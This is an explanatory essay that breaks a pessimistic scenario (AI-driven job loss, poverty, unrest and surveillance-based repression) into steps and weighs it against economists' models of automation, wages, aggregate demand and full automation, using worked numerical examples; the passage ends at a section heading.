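# AI, mass poverty, unrest and state surveillance: how the pessimistic scenario would work and what the evidence says

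## The scenario and the steps it depends on

Some economists, AI researchers and technology executives have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could make economies much richer while leaving most people poorer. In fuller versions of the warning, poverty provokes unrest, which governments suppress with surveillance tools that AI has made cheap. Experts raised similar worries before today's chatbots existed. In Pew Research Center's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*, a 2018 canvassing of technology experts, the five concerns respondents mentioned most often included surveillance and job losses "possibly leading to social upheaval". Other respondents disagreed, including Brad Templeton of Singularity University, who pointed out that more people had jobs than ever before.

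Told in order, the scenario has five steps:

1. AI raises output. Firms and governments produce more with the same number of people, or with fewer.
2. AI displaces workers or lowers their pay. Displacement is the loss of tasks or jobs that people did and machines now do.
3. Lost pay becomes poverty, because neither new work nor transfers make up for it. Transfers are payments from the state to households, such as benefits, pensions or a basic income.
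4. Poverty leads to unrest, meaning collective action outside normal politics, from mass protest and strikes to riots and attacks.
5. States answer with AI surveillance, the use of AI to identify, track or assess people from cameras, communications and records. It becomes a tool of repression when the state uses it to deter or punish political opposition.

Few of the people who give this warning describe the steps in exactly this order, and some of the best known never connect mass poverty caused by AI to state surveillance.

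### Altman's two warnings

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described both ends of the scenario in *Three Observations*, a blog post published on 9 February 2025. Altman (2025) wrote that "the balance of power between capital and labor could easily get messed up" and that this might call for early intervention. A little earlier in the post, he discussed giving individuals more control over the technology, partly by releasing more of it openly. He saw the other likely path as authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations through mass surveillance.

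The post doesn't connect the two warnings or mention poverty or unrest. Altman expected the prices of many goods to fall dramatically, though luxury goods and land might become much more expensive. He suggested a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI (compute is the computing capacity that AI systems run on). He also thought that lowering the cost of AI, which is already OpenAI's business, might be enough on its own.

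Altman's tone has varied since. In a June 2025 post he conceded that whole classes of jobs would go away, but expected the world to get richer so quickly that governments could consider policies they never could before. In March 2026 he told an infrastructure conference that the traditional balance between labor and capital was shifting drastically (Fortune, 2026). Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, also separates the economic and political dangers. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) lists rapid job displacement and concentrated wealth as one risk and AI-enabled totalitarianism as another.

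### Carvalho's tail risk

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho works out a much fuller version in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), which describes what could follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its full sense, AGI means AI that can do all the economically valuable work people can do. Carvalho requires only that models match any human across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and he treats physical work as a matter for robots. He calls the scenario a tail risk, meaning an extreme and improbable outcome. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson had expected AI to lower many people's wages without causing mass joblessness. Carvalho treats that as the ordinary bad case and examines the catastrophic one, in which most of humanity ends up destitute or worse. He gives no probability for it, and his wording shifts between "however unlikely" and "increasingly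 likely" within a single paragraph.

Carvalho thinks earlier automation may be a poor guide to AI's effects because AI takes over cognitive work, which displaced manual workers used to move into. A single AI system can also do many kinds of work, a few firms can sell it worldwide, and governments regard AI as a matter of national security. He uses these features to derive three "amplifiers", mechanisms that would turn an economic shock into a political one.

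In his account, economic concentration begins with governments. Competition with China and a pressing need for growth lead the United States to exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy, intellectual property and data protection. It then finances them, guards their secrets and favors some over others. With cheap capital and light regulation, the favored firms buy energy suppliers, chip makers and software businesses. Once a customer has cut its staff and rebuilt its operations around an AI system, the supplier can raise the price and take much of the gain. A handful of firms could eventually punish a whole country by cutting off its AI, which would have an effect like that of a national strike. Meanwhile, income tax revenue collapses just as demand for welfare jumps, and the state has to bargain with those same firms over what it can finance.

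This part of the argument depends on a few companies staying well ahead of everyone else. Carvalho concedes that this became less likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and openly available model. He still thinks profits could concentrate among companies that build applications on cheap models.

In this scenario, democratic and egalitarian institutions break down regardless of who dominates the market. In Carvalho's reading of history, European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared riots and strikes and needed healthy, educated workers. AGI and capable robots would end the need for workers, and AI surveillance would reduce the fear of unrest. Elites would then have no material reason to pay for schools, pensions or a universal basic income. Other writers have developed this argument under the names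 "intelligence curse" and "gradual disempowerment". Carvalho adds that endless virtual entertainment could keep people quiet. He also imagines rich families whose robots grow their food and make their clothes at home, which would leave the state no market transactions to tax.

The collapse of human productivity is the oddest part of the argument and has the thinnest evidence. Carvalho suggests that human ability could fall, whereas people usually picture AI climbing toward a fixed human level. His example is programming. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode performed like the median entrant in coding contests, and its 2023 successor beat 85 percent of entrants. A school student who reads this has less reason to learn to code, so the next cohort of programmers is weaker, firms automate more, and the machine's lead grows even if the machine doesn't improve. Carvalho describes similar loops in which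 people lose skills that carry over between tasks, learn less from their peers, or grow up among fewer working role models. Research supports several of the individual links, but his evidence for the whole loop is mainly analogies, such as the decline of literacy after the fall of Rome and the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. He also cites studies finding that AI currently makes customer-support staff and software developers more productive.

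Carvalho's scenario differs from the five steps in two ways. First, he thinks GDP could shrink dramatically, rather than grow, if machines replace people, so mass poverty might not occur in a rich economy. Second, surveillance matters before any revolt, because it helps explain why elites could let people become poor in the first place. He does not think this future is inevitable, and he proposes tougher competition policy, legislators chosen partly by lot, and national AI systems in democracies outside the United States.

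### Pay, jobs and poverty are different things

People who warn about AI often switch between saying "workers will lose out", "jobs will vanish" and "people will be poor". These claims are about different quantities, and a few definitions help to keep them apart.

The labor share is the part of national income that people receive for work; the rest goes to owners of capital and land. The real wage is what a wage buys after changes in prices. If every worker earns the same, the two fit together simply:

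real wage = (labor share × real output) ÷ number of workers

A falling labor share does not necessarily make workers poorer. If output doubles and the number of workers stays the same, average pay rises unless the labor share falls by half or more.

Absolute poverty means having too little income to buy a fixed basket of necessities. Relative poverty means having an income far below what is typical in the same society. Statisticians often set the relative poverty line at 50 or 60 percent of the median, the income of the person in the middle.

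Here is an invented economy with ten workers and a few owners. Prices stay constant and necessities cost 3 units a person.

| Case | Output | Labor share | Workers with jobs | Wage | Transfer to each jobless worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 10 | 6 | none |
| Pay lags behind output | 200 | 40% | 10 | 8 | none |
| Pay collapses | 200 | 10% | 10 | 2 | none |
| Half the jobs vanish | 200 | 20% | 5 | 8 | 6 |

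When pay lags, the owners' income triples from 40 to 120 while each worker's income rises by a third. Inequality rises sharply, but there is no unemployment or absolute poverty. Relative poverty does not change because the person with the median income is still a worker. When pay collapses, everyone has a job, but every worker is in absolute poverty. When half the jobs vanish, unemployment is 50 percent, but nobody is poor because the state takes 30 of the owners' 160 units in tax and gives them to the unemployed.

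Some of these gaps have appeared in real economies. Carvalho notes that the US labor share fell sharply as manufacturing moved abroad and unions weakened, without mass unemployment. He also cites research showing that poverty among Americans past working age fell from 30 percent to 13 percent between 1967 and 2000, and that the growth of Social Security benefits can explain the entire drop. So people can live without wages if somebody else keeps supporting them. Whether anybody would is a political question, and Carvalho's argument about elites depends on the answer.

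### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose that AI does raise output. That leaves four steps: lost pay, poverty, unrest and surveillance. Give each of them an even chance, on the condition that the steps before it have already happened. The probability of the whole sequence is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

or about 6 percent. All the probabilities in this section are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. At 80 percent a step the answer is 41 percent, so a person can think every single step likely and still, quite consistently, bet against the full story.

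Forgetting the condition, which is easy to do, can make the answer far too low. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI advances fast and each of the four steps has an 80 percent chance. In the other, it advances slowly and each has a 20 percent chance. Taken alone, each step has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying four of those gives about 6 percent. But the chance of all four is the average of 0.8⁴ and 0.2⁴, which is about 21 percent, more than three times as high. The steps all depend on how fast AI advances, so each one that comes true makes the next more likely.

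Splitting the scenario into steps also shows where people disagree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares optimists' and pessimists' arguments about AI from guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, using language models to break the arguments down. On employment, nearly half of the root disagreements (those that would remain even if the speakers settled some other point) were about forecasts. Another 38 percent were about cause and effect, and under 8 percent were about present facts.

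One of their pairs is Altman and the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread, whether displacement will correct itself without deliberate policy, and whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action. One podcast is a narrow sample, but this disagreement is a good reason not to treat evidence of job losses as evidence for the whole scenario.

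### Routes that skip a step

The 6 percent is the probability of one particular story. The things that happen in the story can also happen in other ways, and surveillance is the clearest case. Keep the even chances, so that lost pay, poverty and unrest all occur with a probability of 12.5 percent. Now suppose that in the remaining 87.5 percent of cases states still build up AI surveillance four times out of ten, for reasons of their own. The total probability of heavy surveillance is

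0.0625 + (0.875 × 0.4) = 0.4125

or about 41 percent, nearly all of it from outside the chain.

Organizations can have reasons to expand surveillance even when no one is protesting. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, writes that AI can infer private facts, such as the state of a person's mental health, from social media posts. That makes personal data more valuable and gives organizations a motive to collect more of it. Defense work can provide another motive. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's deal with the US Department of War, the writer says that mass collection and analysis of people's data with AI should be treated as a risk alongside cybersecurity and bioweapons.

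Unrest can come without poverty. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, draws on the work of Peter Turchin and of Acemoglu and Johnson to describe how inequality could cause it. As inequality grows, more people compete for a place in the elite, and those who fail may try to overthrow it with support from an alienated public. These failed candidates need not be poor. A crackdown does not necessarily follow, because this kind of conflict can weaken the state, although Bales thinks a weak state might later fall to a coup and end up with a strong authoritarian government. He argues only that such interactions are plausible, and he deliberately sets aside AI's benefits.

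Repression could also occur without poverty or unrest. Panagiotis Metaxas, a computer scientist at Wellesley College, described such a future to Pew Research Center in 2018. He expected AI to produce so much wealth that even a small, unequal share would leave most people better off than before. He also expected robot police and the lack of private communication to make it impossible for them to organize against the inequality.

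The steps may also happen in different countries. Ethem Alpaydın, a professor of computer engineering in Istanbul, told Pew that AI would favor the developed countries that build it, and would bring unemployment, lower incomes and unrest to developing countries with mostly unskilled workers and low-tech exports. Developing countries would then find it much harder to arrange the transfers that rescued the jobless in the invented economy, because the owners would be outside their jurisdiction. Carvalho expects governments outside the United States to have this trouble with American AI companies, which can shift their profits to tax havens.

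## What automation does to wages while some work still needs people

A machine that takes over part of the work can raise pay in one economy and lower it in another. Economists have a standard model for working out which will happen, but it applies only while some tasks still need people.

### The task model

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the version of the task model that most later work builds on, and they summarize it in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In a task model, output comes from many separate tasks, each done by labor or by capital. An accounting firm, for example, has to enter invoices, check them, and explain the results to clients. It gives each task to a person unless a machine can do it for less. Automation means that machines become able to do a task that previously needed a person.

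The first result is the displacement effect. The firm needs fewer people for the same output, and those it no longer needs compete for the remaining tasks. As more people do those tasks, each extra hour of that work is worth less, which pushes wages down.

The productivity effect works in the opposite direction, raising demand for tasks that still need people. Because the machine is cheaper, the firm's costs fall, which leaves either its customers or its owners with more money to spend. Clients who pay less for bookkeeping may buy more advice or spend the savings in restaurants.

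Automation always lowers the labor share in this model. It can raise or lower the demand for labor, depending on which of the two effects is larger.

Separately from automation, technology also creates new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. This third force raises both the labor share and the demand for labor. Acemoglu (2023), in *Technology and inequality in the past and the future*, uses it to explain why John Maynard Keynes was wrong when, around 1930, he predicted "technological unemployment". The machines arrived much as Keynes expected, but most workers in industrialized countries now have occupations that didn't exist then, or do quite different work under an old job title.

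In the model, new tasks do not necessarily arrive fast enough. Acemoglu argues that around 1980 industrial technology turned toward automation and away from creating new tasks, partly because of tax policy, changes in research funding and workers' weaker bargaining position.

### A worked example

The two opposing effects of automation fit into one formula. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, use a version of the task model that reduces to this if one unit of capital does as much on an automated task as one worker would:

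Y = (K/b)^b × (L/(1−b))^(1−b)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers and b is the share of tasks that firms have automated. Raising b spreads the capital over more tasks and crowds the workers into fewer. With competitive markets, workers receive the share 1−b of output, so

wage = (1−b) × Y/L

Suppose better AI raises b from 0.4 to 0.5 while the number of workers and the amount of capital stay the same, and everyone who wants a job has one both before and after the change. The table shows the result for three economies that differ only in their capital-labor ratio, which is the amount of machines, buildings and computers per worker.

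| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Labor share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.92 → 6.32 (+28%) | 60% → 50% | 2.95 → 3.16 (+7%) |
| 3 | 3.04 → 3.46 (+14%) | 60% → 50% | 1.83 → 1.73 (−5%) |
| 1 | 1.96 → 2.00 (+2%) | 60% → 50% | 1.18 → 1.00 (−15%) |

In every row, the labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent, a drop of one sixth. Output per worker has to rise by a fifth to keep pay from falling. It rises by more than that in the first economy and by less in the other two, so pay rises only in the first. Pay stays the same at about 5 units of capital per worker. Automation that lowers the labor share can therefore raise or reduce pay, depending on how much capital each worker has.

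Capital per worker matters because it determines how much a firm saves by automating. Where capital is abundant it is cheap to rent, and workers are expensive by comparison. Before the change, a worker costs 15 times as much as a unit of capital in the first economy, 4.5 times as much in the second and 1.5 times as much in the third. For a small increase in b, the proportional change in the wage, per unit of b, is

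ln(wage ÷ rental price of capital) − 1/(1−b)

The first term is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect. At the starting point, they come to 2.71 − 1.67 = 1.04 in the first economy and 1.50 − 1.67 = −0.17 in the second.

The displacement term grows as b approaches 1, because each further task is a larger share of the tasks workers have left. Wages can therefore rise in early rounds of automation and fall in later ones. With 10 units of capital per worker, the wage peaks when firms have automated about 54 percent of tasks. At 80 percent, the wage has fallen to 2.08, well below where it started, although output is higher than at any earlier stage. Evidence that past automation raised wages comes from the early rounds, so it is less reassuring about later ones.

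### So-so automation

The last row of the table is an example of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so automation", technology that displaces workers but adds little to output. By the end of the change in that economy, a machine costs exactly as much as the worker it could replace. Firms save almost nothing on the last tasks they automate, so the productivity effect hardly offsets the displacement.

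If a shop pays a cashier $20 an hour, a self-checkout machine that costs $19 an hour is worth installing. It removes $20 of wages and leaves $1 for lower prices or higher profits, which won't create much work for anyone else. If the machine cost $2 an hour, the cashier would still lose the job, but $18 would be available to spend on other things. For a given set of automated tasks, machines that save little money are therefore worse for wages than machines that save a lot. Better AI can still be worse for workers overall, since it may also automate more tasks.

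### What happens when owners invest

The example holds capital fixed, which is reasonable for a year or two. Over a longer period, automation encourages investment by raising the return on capital. In the economy with 3 units of capital per worker, that return rises by 42 percent when b goes from 0.4 to 0.5. If investors then raise capital per worker by 11 percent, to 3.33 units, the wage returns to 1.83. Any further investment leaves workers better off than they were before the automation.

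The investment depends on who receives the extra income and how much of it they save. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) starts from the economist Nicholas Kaldor's idea that a country's total saving depends on how its income is divided between wages and profits. If people save a larger share of profits than of wages, a shift from wages to profits can help pay for the next round of machines.

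The outcome can also be worse than the simple example suggests. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models households that differ in skill and wealth. In the bad case, automation makes existing equipment obsolete and makes it harder for low-skilled workers to move up, while the profits go to a narrow group. The economy ends up with less capital and less consumption than it would have without automation. Capital and consumption both rise when productivity gains are larger, less equipment becomes obsolete and ownership is broader. Bayraktar describes the bad case as a stress test. Reversing only the assumption about moving up is enough to raise consumption. A rough comparison with US data puts the current economy near the boundary between the two cases.

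### Estimates of where the line falls

Two papers from 2026 formalize the point about labor shares and assess which side of the threshold real economies are on. Both reach optimistic conclusions, but neither settles the question.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that the wage-maximizing labor share depends only on the capital-labor ratio, assuming that firms compete and that doubling both capital and labor doubles output. In their example, the wage-maximizing share is about 62 percent with 3 units of capital per worker and about 46 percent with 10. More automation can raise average pay if an economy's labor share is above the wage-maximizing level, but lowers pay if the share is already below it.

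They then estimate the relationship for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and for eleven other rich countries since 1995. In all twelve, the labor share appears to be above the wage-maximizing level. For the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labor share (for example, from 60 to 59.4 percent) goes with a 2.4 percent rise in the average wage. By this estimate, the falling labor share accounts for about 16 percent of American wage growth over the period.

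The 2.4 figure is less reliable than the theorem because its formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so it depends on the units used to measure capital. Switching from dollars to thousands of dollars would make that logarithm negative for the United States and could reverse the result. The worked example avoids this problem only by defining a unit of capital as the amount that does one worker's job on a task, and nobody knows how many dollars that amount is worth in a real economy.

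Another limit, which Autor and Kausik acknowledge, is that wages fall if the labor share falls because firms gain market power without becoming more productive. Carvalho's scenario, in which a few AI suppliers raise prices on captive customers, is an example. The result also concerns the average wage, which can rise while pay falls in particular occupations.

In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026), whether more AI lowers wages depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI, which measures how readily firms swap one for the other. If the elasticity is 2, a 1 percent fall in the price of AI relative to the wage leads firms to use 2 percent more AI per worker. More AI replaces some labor, but it also raises output, which increases demand for both labor and AI. The replacement effect is larger, and the wage falls, only if the elasticity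 is above about 3.03, which is 1 divided by 0.33, the assumed share of income that goes to ordinary physical capital.

For any elasticity of substitution between 1 and 3.03, more AI lowers labor's share but raises the wage. Wabenga Yango assumes a value of 2 and considers one above 3.03 implausible, since most published estimates are between 0.4 and 0.7 and the high ones reach only about 1.3. But those estimates are for capital in general, which has mostly meant buildings, vehicles and machinery, and Wabenga Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. A system that can do most of what an office worker does might well be a much closer substitute for labor than a forklift is, so the older estimates can't rule out an elasticity high enough to lower wages.

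### The lump-of-labor fallacy

The amount of work in an economy isn't fixed, so work done by machines doesn't necessarily leave less for people. People sometimes overlook this and treat the number of jobs AI could do as a forecast of unemployment, a mistake economists call the lump-of-labor fallacy. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, gives the usual example of cash machines. They took over part of a bank teller's job, but they also made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers went up.

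Albrecht, an economist, also argues that people would keep some work even if AI were better at everything. Suppose AI is 100 times as productive as a person at coding and 10 times as productive at in-person care. In the time AI takes to do the care work a person does in an hour, it could write code that would take a person ten hours. A person who does that care work gives up only one hour of coding. People therefore have what economists call a comparative advantage in care, so it makes sense to leave the care to them and use the AI for code.

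The argument refutes the claim that each automated job adds one person to the permanently unemployed, but much less follows from it about pay. In the second and third rows of the table, the amount of work isn't fixed and there is no unemployment, yet wages still fall. Albrecht accepts that wages may fall in the affected tasks and describes lower wages as the adjustment that keeps people competitive. Comparative advantage doesn't limit how far wages can fall. The argument also depends on AI capacity being scarce, since an AI system with spare capacity can do the care work as well without doing less of anything else.

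The people who lose their jobs won't necessarily get the new ones. The labor-market analyst Guy Berger is fairly confident that AI won't cause lasting mass unemployment, but he expects significant and often very unpleasant disruption, with lower wages and costly moves for the workers it affects (*Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, 2026).

### Could lost pay leave firms without customers?

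Another argument for pessimism is that firms may be unable to sell everything they produce, a possibility left out of the discussion so far. Workers spend most of their income and owners save more of theirs, so moving income from workers to owners could reduce total spending. Firms would then sell less and lay off more people, which would reduce spending further.

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah, made this argument famous in February 2026. It is a fictional memo dated June 2028. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes the scenario, in which companies replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which allows further layoffs. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent, the US stock market falls 38 percent, and formerly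 well-paid borrowers stop paying their mortgages. Citrini calls the machines' output "ghost GDP" because it counts in the national accounts but never circulates among consumers.

The essay's preface, as reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". The essay illustrates the argument but provides no evidence for it. It does identify a plausible weak point in the economy. The top fifth of American earners account for between 47 and 65 percent of consumer spending, according to figures Chen (2026) compiles in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, and many of them do the kind of office work that AI may automate first. Chen models the spiral mathematically, but assumes the spending rates that drive it and presents the result as a stress test.

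The arithmetic is easier to follow in an example by the economist Alex Imas. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, supposes that workers spend 90 percent of any extra income and owners spend 20 percent. People also spend a baseline of 38 whatever their income. With output at 100 and a labor share of 60 percent, total spending is

38 + (0.9 × 60) + (0.2 × 40) = 100

so firms can sell everything they make. Then AI cuts the labor share to 5 percent. Goods become much cheaper, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Output and spending now match at about 52, a fall of nearly half, while machines that could produce far more stand idle.

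In this version, the money that owners don't spend disappears. With these numbers, output would begin to fall as soon as the labor share dropped below about 57 percent, so almost any automation would be ruinous. Normally, savings finance investment. When people want to save more, interest rates fall until companies borrow the money to build something. Imas adds investment in a second version and finds that output can still collapse, but only if interest rates can't fall far enough. To keep output at 100, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than half. Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, because the labor share is unlikely to fall so far so fast, rich people keep finding new things to want, and governments would probably step in first.

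*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might keep replacing workers even if they could see that they were losing customers as a result. In one illustrative example, replacing a worker who earns $1 saves the employer 70 cents and costs the whole industry 35 cents in sales. If the industry has ten equal firms, the employer bears only 3.5 cents of that loss and its rivals bear the rest. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for all of them together, and twice as much if there are very many firms. The basic model fixes wages and assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Relaxing these assumptions shrinks the problem but does not remove it. The excess automation in the model is still far from an economic collapse, and the money one industry loses may be spent in another.

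Albrecht replies to Citrini that "ghost GDP" cannot exist, because every dollar of output is a dollar of income for somebody. If labor's share of income falls, the money goes to owners, who spend some of it and save the rest, and the savings finance investment such as data centers. This accounting is correct, but it doesn't rule out a slump, because output also equals income in a depression, when both are lower. Albrecht's stronger objection is that Citrini's scenario requires consumer spending to collapse while investment in AI booms, and Citrini never explains how both could happen at once.

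The other half of the reply concerns prices. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that AI companies can earn billions from a flood of new goods only if prices are low enough for most people to buy a lot of them. Berger similarly asks what all the extra output would be for in a world of rapid growth and mass unemployment. In Lichtenberg's account, the trading firm Citadel Securities adds that the spiral would face a physical limit, because replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more compute than firms use now. That would push up the price of compute, and firms would stop automating wherever it cost more than human labor.

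In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the effect of automation depends on economic policy, which both sides leave out. If policymakers don't respond to the shift in income away from workers, the result can be a slump with high unemployment, even as productivity rises. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, the same technology produces a boom, and in time workers consume more than before, because output grows enough to outweigh their smaller share of it.

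The central bank's job is hard, however. At first, automation reduces the demand for labor, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise instead, and the bank has to tolerate that inflation. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero, which central banks can't easily set. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidizing employment or cutting taxes on labor, which would hold down costs and support workers' incomes. They do not claim that a slump is the most likely outcome.

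These replies make a collapse in spending look avoidable, but avoiding one would do little to protect workers. Cowen expects the economy to keep going "whether or not the resulting distribution pleases your sense of morality". Imas warns that if most people lost their main source of income, the harm could be great even while GDP grows. If owners' spending and investment can replace what workers used to spend, companies can do without workers as customers. That weakens the argument, sometimes made by optimists, that companies could never let most people become poor because nobody would be left to buy their products.

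## What happens to wages if machines can do all work

In the task model, there is always some work that machines can't do. With AGI, machines could do that work too. The economist Philip Trammell points out in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that in almost any economic model of full automation, output rises a lot and the labor share falls a lot. Total wages are output multiplied by the labor share, so they could rise or fall.

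### Tasks in order of complexity

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into tasks much smaller than the duties in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' faces and grading problem sets. They rank these tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the compute a machine needs. This ranking often differs from how hard people find the work, since walking over uneven ground takes far more compute than adding numbers.

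Machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and only people can do more complex ones. That level rises as computing improves. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, there will always be some that machines can't do. But a human brain has finite computing capacity, which suggests that there is a most complex task and that machines will eventually be able to do it too.

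New occupations don't change this conclusion. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat new tasks as a separate force that helps workers. But Korinek and Suh argue that a new job such as prompt engineering only recombines small tasks people already did, like deciding what they want, writing it down and judging the result, so a machine that can do those tasks can also do the new job.

As in the earlier worked example, one unit of capital does as much on an automated task as one worker. While capital is plentiful, people do only what machines can't, and they earn more than a machine does. As the frontier advances, there are eventually more workers than the remaining human tasks can usefully absorb. Some of them go back to work that machines also do, and from then on a worker earns exactly as much as one unit of capital. With K units of capital and L workers, this happens when

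share of tasks automated = K ÷ (K + L)

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. This can happen by the time firms have automated 75 percent of tasks if there are 3 units of capital per worker, or 91 percent if there are 10. The fall can also be abrupt. In one example with 10 units of capital per worker and tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, the wage rises until firms have automated a little over 80 percent of tasks, then drops by about 85 percent before they reach 91 percent.

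### The race with investment

Automation also encourages investment, which pushes wages up because more capital per worker makes labor scarce again. If investors could build machines instantly, every advance in automation short of the last task would raise wages. If they built none, wages would rise at first and then fall. Real economies are somewhere in between. Once machines can do every task, though, more investment no longer raises wages, and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns.

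With Korinek and Suh's numbers, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. No country has sustained growth close to that rate, which follows from assuming that machines can make more machines without people. Even if human tasks never run out completely, wages end up stuck at the level of a machine's earnings if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by more than 18 percent a year. Wages grow fastest when that share shrinks by 9 percent a year.

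Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, all starting with 61 percent of tasks automated and a labor share of 66 percent. The dates in the two AGI scenarios come from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise forever, as output grows by about 2 percent a year |
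| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do everything by year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Machines can do everything by year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks within a few years, but never all of them | Collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year while the wage doesn't grow at all. The starting values imply a wage of 1.40 before the transition and 0.50 after the collapse, a drop of nearly two thirds. Wages recover after the bout of automation because investors keep building machines while automation slows, until there are again too few workers for the tasks that only people can do. Wages might follow this pattern if AI quickly took over office work but left a lot of other work to people.

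The outlook is worse if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh add minerals to the business-as-usual scenario, the best of the four for workers, and give the minerals' owners 10 percent of income. Wages then peak after about 10 years. After 25 years, a worker earns no more than a machine, even though some tasks still require people. Because the supply of minerals is fixed, each additional machine adds less to output than the one before. Investors eventually stop adding machines but automation continues, so investment always falls behind automation.

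Automated research could have the opposite effect. If AI speeds up technological progress, each machine and each worker produces more. Even people who earn only as much as a machine would then get richer, and in this version of the model their pay grows explosively. Korinek and Suh think AI will probably accelerate progress and fixed resources will probably hold it back eventually, but they don't model the two together.

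### Pay tied to the cost of compute

Restrepo, who joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council in 2025, is less pessimistic about wages. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines AGI as knowing how to do any kind of work with a finite, though possibly enormous, amount of compute. If patients value a therapist's human touch, for example, a machine may need far more compute to make up for lacking it. In the paper's model, compute includes the energy and equipment that AI needs for physical work, and its supply grows without limit.

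Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without either more of it or an endless rise in its price. Producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing scientific research are likely examples. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics as examples.

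Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. If only people produced energy, for example, the rest of the economy would outgrow the energy supply, and energy would become valuable enough to justify using compute to produce it. People may keep some supplementary work, because so many workers are available at such low pay that it isn't worth using compute to replace them.

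If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

output = A × (compute + compute-equivalent of all workers)

where A is what one unit of compute produces and a worker's compute-equivalent is the amount of compute needed to replace that worker. Each worker earns A times this amount. People who do supplementary work that machines don't do earn less than it would cost to replace them. The labor share therefore can't exceed the workers' part of the total in brackets.

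Suppose there are 100 workers, one unit of compute can replace any of them, and each unit of compute produces 1 unit of output. Before AGI, the workers had no compute and each produced 0.8 units of output.

| | Total wages | Income from compute | Labor share | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 80 | 0 | 100% | 0.8 |
| 9,900 units of compute | 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 1 |
| 99,000 units of compute | 100 | 99,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

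In the second row, human work is 1 percent of total capacity, so workers receive 1 percent of income. Each worker still earns more than before, but pay then stays at 1 however much compute the economy adds.

The world is a long way from the second row, by the estimates Restrepo cites. A human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and in 2023 all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Computing capacity would have to double another 23 to 30 times before 8 billion people made up only 1 percent of the total. It would take fewer doublings if AI could do a person's work with less computation than a brain uses.

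Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If they did, workers would be adding less to output than they used to produce without AGI. A representative group of them could then raise total output by setting up a zone without AGI and producing what they did before. But competitive markets already make total output as large as possible, so wages can't fall that far.

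This guarantee covers workers as a group, but individuals can still end up worse off. If compute is the scarce input, automation spreads gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, firms automate each task as soon as they can, and workers whose last remaining task is automated take an immediate pay cut.

### Why the two models disagree about pay

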